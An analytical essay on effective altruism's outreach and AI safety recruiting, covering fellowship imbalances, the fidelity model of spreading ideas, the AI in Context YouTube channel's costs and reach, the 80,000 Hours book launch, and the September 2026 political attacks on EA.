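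If the review is right, the crowds Ball describes and the shortages employers report can both exist. The review also weakens the case for recruiting mainly young people, because the field already has plenty of juniors and too few people to train them. One experienced manager or researcher may help it more than several new graduates would.

Some people think the field also recruits for the wrong kind of work. In *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, Clay (2025) counted more than twenty full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who didn't want to do research. Yet 25 EA leaders said in a survey that the skills they most wanted were leadership, policy expertise and media engagement. Clay argued that the imbalance sustains itself. Young people see mostly research programmes and assume research is the way in. Graduates of those programmes can then show their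 commitment more easily than outsiders, which helps them get management and policy jobs too, even if they are best at research.

A commenter with a lot of hiring experience would still choose a former researcher over a manager with a business degree, because it is easier to teach a technical person to manage people than to teach a manager enough technical knowledge to set priorities. That objection is strong for jobs that involve technical decisions, but weaker for marketing, events or finance. Clay thanks Forristal and 23 other people for their thoughts but takes sole responsibility for the opinions, so Forristal may not agree with them.

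Marketing can bring in capable people whom the field then fails to use. Marais (2026) wrote in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* that a video by AI in Context, the channel Forristal helped start, drew her into the subject. Marais, a freelance web designer, spent the next six months treating her paid work as a side project. She redesigned web pages for two AI safety organisations as a volunteer, took courses and went to EA events. By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no paid contract in the field.

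One commenter on her post thought people should stop saying AI safety needs generalists when it needs highly skilled ones. Ben West, who was trying to hire some, couldn't find a good way to say this in a job ad. He worried that asking for a "highly skilled generalist" would mostly test how confident people were, which is similar to the problem Forristal had described to Ball.

### People who can't change jobs

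Most people who worry about AI can't switch to working on it full-time. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours wrote *Feel powerless about AI risk?* for them, published in the organisation's Substack newsletter on 25 November 2026. It proposes seven projects and asks readers to choose one and start that week. Wiblin wants people to talk candidly to friends, family and colleagues, to express their views repeatedly on social media, and to write to, call and visit their elected representatives.

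Wiblin argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but don't treat it as one of the most important issues. If they did, politicians would be afraid of being blamed for a disaster after ignoring a warning. He thinks the American government could then stop the race to superintelligence without much difficulty, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it and the necessary machines come from a handful of factories. A treaty with China would be easier if China also saw the race as too dangerous. Otherwise he suggests persuasion, concessions, threats and, as a last resort, sabotage.

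The plan depends on voters caring more about AI than about most other issues, and on governments responding before it is too late. But Wiblin also gives a reason to speak up that doesn't depend on politics, which is that a conversation might lead somebody else to take a full-time job in the field. A worried parent or colleague could reach an experienced professional who would never notice an ad for students.

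## Should effective altruism compete harder for public attention?

Wiblin wants individual readers to speak up about AI. A year earlier, Forristal had argued that the EA movement as a whole was too quiet. On 2 December 2025 she posted a quick take, a short and informal kind of forum post, which now heads the thread *Bella's Quick takes* (2025). She wrote that EAs were trying to win the "attention arms race" by not playing, and that this could be a mistake. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

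1. EA's ideas and culture took shape in the early 2010s, when people used the internet differently.
2. People now find ideas in other places and engage with them in other ways, and EA has reacted too little.
3. EA's manner is calm, rational and dry, which makes it hard to get attention today.
4. If EA doesn't adapt, it risks becoming less and less relevant.
5. It should therefore consider a push to bring its messages, and the way it delivers them, up to date.

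Forristal's argument is about media. She doesn't mention AI, and the same points would apply to a charity that hands out mosquito nets. Her argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the people EA would gain are worth more than the money, time and existing members it might lose. Her own experience with ads gives some reason to doubt this, since the people they brought in were less inclined to change careers. Many readers disagreed with her, mostly because of what they thought EA might lose.

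### Would louder marketing help?

A user called Kestrel thought EA was far from irrelevant, since about 3,000 people were due at its largest conference ever that weekend. Kestrel also thought EA attracts people who like boring things that work and dislike heavy marketing. In Kestrel's view, these people contribute a lot, and more marketing might drive them away. Anyone who wanted a better-marketed version could join the School of Moral Ambition, a separate organisation with similar ideas.

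The conference is weak evidence against Forristal, because it shows how keen existing members are, not how many young people have never heard of EA. Another user, QuantumForest, similarly argued that people have to come across an idea before they will read a book about it or travel to a conference. To find out whether marketing drives good people away, EA groups could ask those who leave why they left, but nobody in the thread had such data.

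The next day Kestrel narrowed the objection. Marketing for AI safety was already going so well that Kestrel felt uneasy about it, and the worry about putting people off applied mostly to outreach for EA's general principles. If that is right, organisations could promote AI safety heavily while doing little to promote EA itself. Forristal doesn't distinguish between the two in the argument.

Yarrow Bouchard thought money spent on short vertical videos and short text posts would be wasted, because people scroll through them to relax and rarely follow a link to anything longer. Some comedians with large TikTok followings, for example, had brought almost nobody over to YouTube. Bouchard thought long video essays were much better, but that the best ones take as much work as a low-budget film and need an unusually charming presenter.

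Gergo, another user, replied that a short video can work as a hook. Some ads let people share their contact details without leaving the platform, so an organisation can email them later, when they are readier to read. Gergo occasionally met people who had first seen an 80,000 Hours ad and were now doing impressive things. Amplify, a group that uses social media ads to find people, had collected similar stories and was running small tests comparing the long-term results of ads on LinkedIn and Meta.

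Both sides relied on anecdotes, as Gergo more or less admitted by calling EA marketing a field in its infancy. Tests like Amplify's could settle this dispute. But Bouchard also thought that platforms such as Twitter and TikTok damage people's ability to think, and that it is best to leave them. Gergo considered this a separate issue from whether they can attract talent cheaply. Testing ads won't resolve that disagreement, because it is about whether EA should use harmful platforms even if they work.

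Forristal asked Bouchard to say more about short videos and agreed about long ones. She said she was "super excited" by high-quality video essays and had helped start AI in Context with their creators in mind.

### The fidelity model

Pablo suggested that EAs might be staying out of the arms race on purpose, because they accept the "fidelity model". Kerry Vaughan set out this model in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017), while at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Fidelity means how accurately an idea is passed on. Vaughan compared the distortion of ideas to the children's game in which a message changes as players whisper it down a line.

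Vaughan judged a way of spreading ideas by four things:

- breadth, or how many ideas it can cover
- depth, or how much nuance it allows
- environment, or whether people are in a setting where they might change their minds
- feedback, or whether the speaker can adjust the message over time

A heated political argument on Twitter does badly on all four, while a long private conversation does well. Vaughan's main example was earning to give, the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. Its supporters had written long papers about when this makes sense, but newspapers turned it into headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

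Vaughan thought such simplifications could do lasting harm, and used a model from Owen Cotton-Barratt to explain why. The model separates how much people know about EA from how favourably they feel towards it. If publicity introduces more people to a poor version of EA, some who would have liked the real ideas may reject them for good. Forristal had accepted this risk in 2023, when she called it "idea inoculation". CEA moved away from the mass media and towards books, podcasts and in-person meetings.

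The model explains how publicity can backfire but not how often it does. Vaughan's evidence was a handful of headlines, and nobody counted the readers who came to EA because of them. Eli Rose, replying to Forristal, thought videos could be funny and light and still convey the ideas, especially if the people in them were sincere. Gergo argued that short clips don't have to sacrifice fidelity, because they only need to lead people to longer material. But many viewers may not follow the link, so the clip shouldn't be misleading by itself.

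The forum post *Why social media algorithms are actively hurting EA* adds a drawback that Vaughan didn't discuss. Its author complains that the versions of EA ideas that trend online are often unrecognisable to the researchers behind them, who then spend hours correcting hostile readings on Twitter.

Some critics would object to louder outreach even if it worked and kept the ideas accurate. In May 2026, the user hbesceli argued in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* that CEA was too focused on growth. hbesceli thought the main question should be whether EA lives by its principles, and saw serious reasons to worry that it had become more ideological and less interested in the truth. Better data on videos wouldn't bring hbesceli much closer to Forristal, who was worried about the movement going unnoticed, because hbesceli's concern was whether it was worth joining.

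### AI in Context

The best test of Forristal's proposal so far is AI in Context, the YouTube channel that 80,000 Hours launched in July 2025. Chana Messinger's video team makes the channel's long, cinematic documentaries about AI risk, which Aric Floyd presents and Phoebe Brooks directs and edits.

Its first video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, retells *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which companies build superintelligent AI within a few years. The second is about an episode in which Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, called itself "MechaHitler". Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, gave these results:

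| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Staff hours | about 450 | about 450 (assumed) |
| Total cost with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per engagement hour | $0.11 | $0.39 |

She dated the view counts December 2024 but must have meant December 2025. Her rounded totals give about $0.42 per hour for the second video, not $0.39. Both details are minor compared with the size of the audience. The team had expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views.

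This is strong evidence that people connected to EA can win attention on YouTube with long videos, but weaker evidence about why. Messinger credited Floyd's charm and knowledge of the subject, as well as the cinematic look, which she called a lucky accident. But she also thought the topic was probably a major factor, since a BBC video about *AI 2027* had also been an outlier success, and another YouTuber's video on it did about eight times as well as her average. An email to the 80,000 Hours newsletter's 500,000 subscribers helped at the start. The second video was less popular but still passed a million views, so the first one's success wasn't entirely luck.

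The team also competes for clicks. According to *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, the team makes dozens of versions of each video's thumbnail (the small picture people see before they click), most of them after launch.

As with the earlier paid videos, an hour of watching is probably worth less than an hour of reading on the website. Readers have usually gone looking for career advice, whereas YouTube recommends videos to many people who will never consider working on AI. Watching is also more passive. But viewers are less likely than readers to have found 80,000 Hours some other way, which makes reaching them more valuable. Messinger thought an hour of watching could reasonably be valued at anywhere from a three-hundredth to a third of an hour of reading.

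If an hour of watching is worth a third of an hour of reading, the AI 2027 video was worth about 467,000 hours of reading, or roughly three years of all the time people spent on the website at its 2024 rate. Each equivalent reading hour would then cost about $0.33. If an hour of watching is worth only a three-hundredth as much as an hour of reading, the video was worth under 4,700 hours, or about eleven days of website use, at about $33 per hour. Messinger said even $33 was towards the cheaper end of what 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile for its other programmes.

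She also gave a reason to be careful with older viewing figures. She said viewers watched an average of 23.3% of the earlier paid video on AI, far below the 58.7% Forristal reported in 2024, and she didn't explain the difference. Viewers watched an average of 29% of the AI 2027 video, which was much longer.

### What viewers learned and did

A commenter under the retrospective thought the AI 2027 video had left out important caveats. The scenario depends heavily on its authors' intuitions, and critics say choices in its forecasting model largely determine the results, whatever data goes in. It also relies on extrapolating a graph by METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and some researchers think the graph can't support such predictions. The commenter felt the video implied that most experts agreed with its main assumptions, and cited a 2025 survey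 in which 76% of respondents thought existing approaches were unlikely to lead to AGI.

AI has advanced quickly since that survey, so its answers may be out of date. But the complaint is mainly that viewers didn't learn how uncertain the forecast was or how it was made, and later progress doesn't change that. Although the video was long and careful, this is the kind of loss Vaughan warned about. Matt Reardon similarly criticized the video for telling a story without making an argument.

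The third video was partly an attempt to make one. Messinger and Floyd (2026) announced it in *New Video* on 10 March 2026, when the first had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million. It adapts *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who think superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours and also spoke to people with different views, including a congressman and a former AI adviser to Donald Trump. The team explained where it disagreed with the book. One viewer worried that the video was too technical for a general audience, so the added depth may have reduced its reach.

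There is very little evidence about how the videos affect careers. A commenter from Animal Charity Evaluators asked what the team was evaluating the videos for, since attention isn't the same as impact. Messinger replied in January 2026 that the commenter was basically right. The team hadn't settled on a final measure and didn't know how much impact it was having. It had no good data on who was watching or whether they behaved differently afterwards.

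Some viewers have changed careers, such as Marais, the web designer, but there seems to be no public count of them. Outside comparisons don't count career changes either. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* proposes rating channels by "quality-adjusted viewer-minute, per dollar spent". This is a sensible way to compare costs, but it doesn't distinguish a viewer who applies for a job from one who enjoys the film and forgets it.

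The channel therefore supports Forristal's claim that better videos can reach far more people, but not yet her unstated premise that reaching them is worth the cost. Because the videos are about AI and not EA, they barely address Kestrel's worry about promoting EA's principles.

### The book

The *80,000 Hours* book is a closer test of that worry. Benjamin Todd's new edition came out in the United States on 26 May 2026, and Forristal hoped it would bring "EA-per-se growth", meaning growth of the movement itself and not just one cause. It covers careers in general, although 80,000 Hours added two chapters on AI, including one on why AI is society's most pressing issue. Penguin Random House published it, making the guide available in ordinary bookshops for the first time.

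A book is an old-fashioned way to compete for attention, and a safe one by Vaughan's standards because it has room for detail. The campaign around it was more modern, with Forristal asking forum users on launch day to share the announcement on social media and post reviews on Amazon and Goodreads. The same week, Zershaaneh Qureshi told the 80,000 Hours audience that early orders would help the book reach bestseller lists.

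In March Forristal had asked forum users to criticise the book's cover, which combines a pie chart with a clock face. Tobias Häberli preferred it to the old one but thought a stranger might not know whether the book was about careers, time management or finishing work at five o'clock. SiobhanBall found the subtitle flat and wondered how the book differed from Rutger Bregman's *Moral Ambition*. These are small complaints from people who already know EA, and they aren't evidence of how the public reacted.

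On launch day Forristal was excited but "very nervous", and wrote that she didn't know how people would receive it. Its reception is still hard to judge, because neither she nor 80,000 Hours seems to have published sales figures, and sales alone wouldn't show whether readers joined EA or changed careers.

### The attacks of September 2026

EA soon got more attention than any book launch could have brought it. In September 2026, several prominent figures in AI called for slower development, and the Trump administration responded by attacking EA. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, as reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said groups linked to EA belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. His administration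 argues that the AI safety worldview would make America fall behind China.

The attacks may not have worked as intended. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cited a recent *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. They asked whether the administration was giving EA its biggest platform ever. But the poll measures fear of AI, and people can share that fear while disliking EA.

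In the EA Forum thread *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, Geoffrey Miller called the situation the most serious PR crisis in the movement's history. Miller, a conservative who supports AI safety, was angry that EA's leaders seemed to be doing so little. Some users wanted a crisis communications team, while others thought replies would only draw more attacks. CEA's media relations manager said its team was taking the situation seriously. A user called James estimated that CEA spent only about 4% of its 2025 budget on marketing and communications. He wanted it to spend 10% or 15%, so that people would first hear about EA from organisations that support it.

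James's point strengthens the case Forristal made nine months earlier. The fidelity model is most persuasive when the public would otherwise hear nothing about EA. Once a president's allies are describing EA to millions of people, even a rough account from EA's own side might be more accurate than theirs. CEA's head, Zachary Robinson, seemed to be thinking along similar lines in November, when he told AFP that EA could explain itself better and that people were now curious about it (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, eNCA, 2026).

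In Miller's thread, Forristal said this might be the worst PR crisis EA had faced, but that the most accurate measure of interest she had was Wikipedia page views. By that measure it looked smaller than "the OpenAI board drama" and much smaller than FTX. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days. Fortune (2023) reported at the time that at least two of the board members had ties to EA. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the public face of EA and was later convicted of fraud.

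Forristal added that interest still seemed to be rising on a chart covering several years, but had fallen a lot over the previous thirty days. Miller doubted that angry Trump supporters would read an encyclopedia before attacking EA. Forristal agreed that this could bias the measure, which she called "an imperfect proxy", but she knew of nothing more accurate.

Page views are good for comparing curiosity over time because Wikipedia publishes them daily and the same article existed during all three events. But they don't show who the readers were or what they thought of EA afterwards, and they depend on how people hear the news. Suppose ten million people see a post that calls EA un-American and one in a thousand looks up EA on Wikipedia, while two million read a long article about FTX and one in twenty does. The post would reach five times as many people but lead to only 10,000 page views,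 compared with 100,000 from the article. Many people also now ask a chatbot what they would once have looked up on Wikipedia, so the 2026 figures could understate curiosity.

The fall in page visits over thirty days also suggests only that fewer people were looking EA up. Someone who decided in September that the movement was a cult had no need to visit the page again in October. One user in the thread argued that FTX was a scandal and the attacks were not, but a political attack could attract less curiosity than a fraud and still do more harm to AI safety by turning one party against it.

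Measuring reputation would require asking people, before and after the attacks, whether they had heard of EA and what they thought of it, and then comparing supporters of each party. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, by the philosopher Peter Singer (2026), cites *The Economist* for the claim that most people familiar with EA's tenets support it. That is encouraging, but people who know its tenets were probably more sympathetic than average to begin with, and Miller was worried about the millions who had only heard the slogan.
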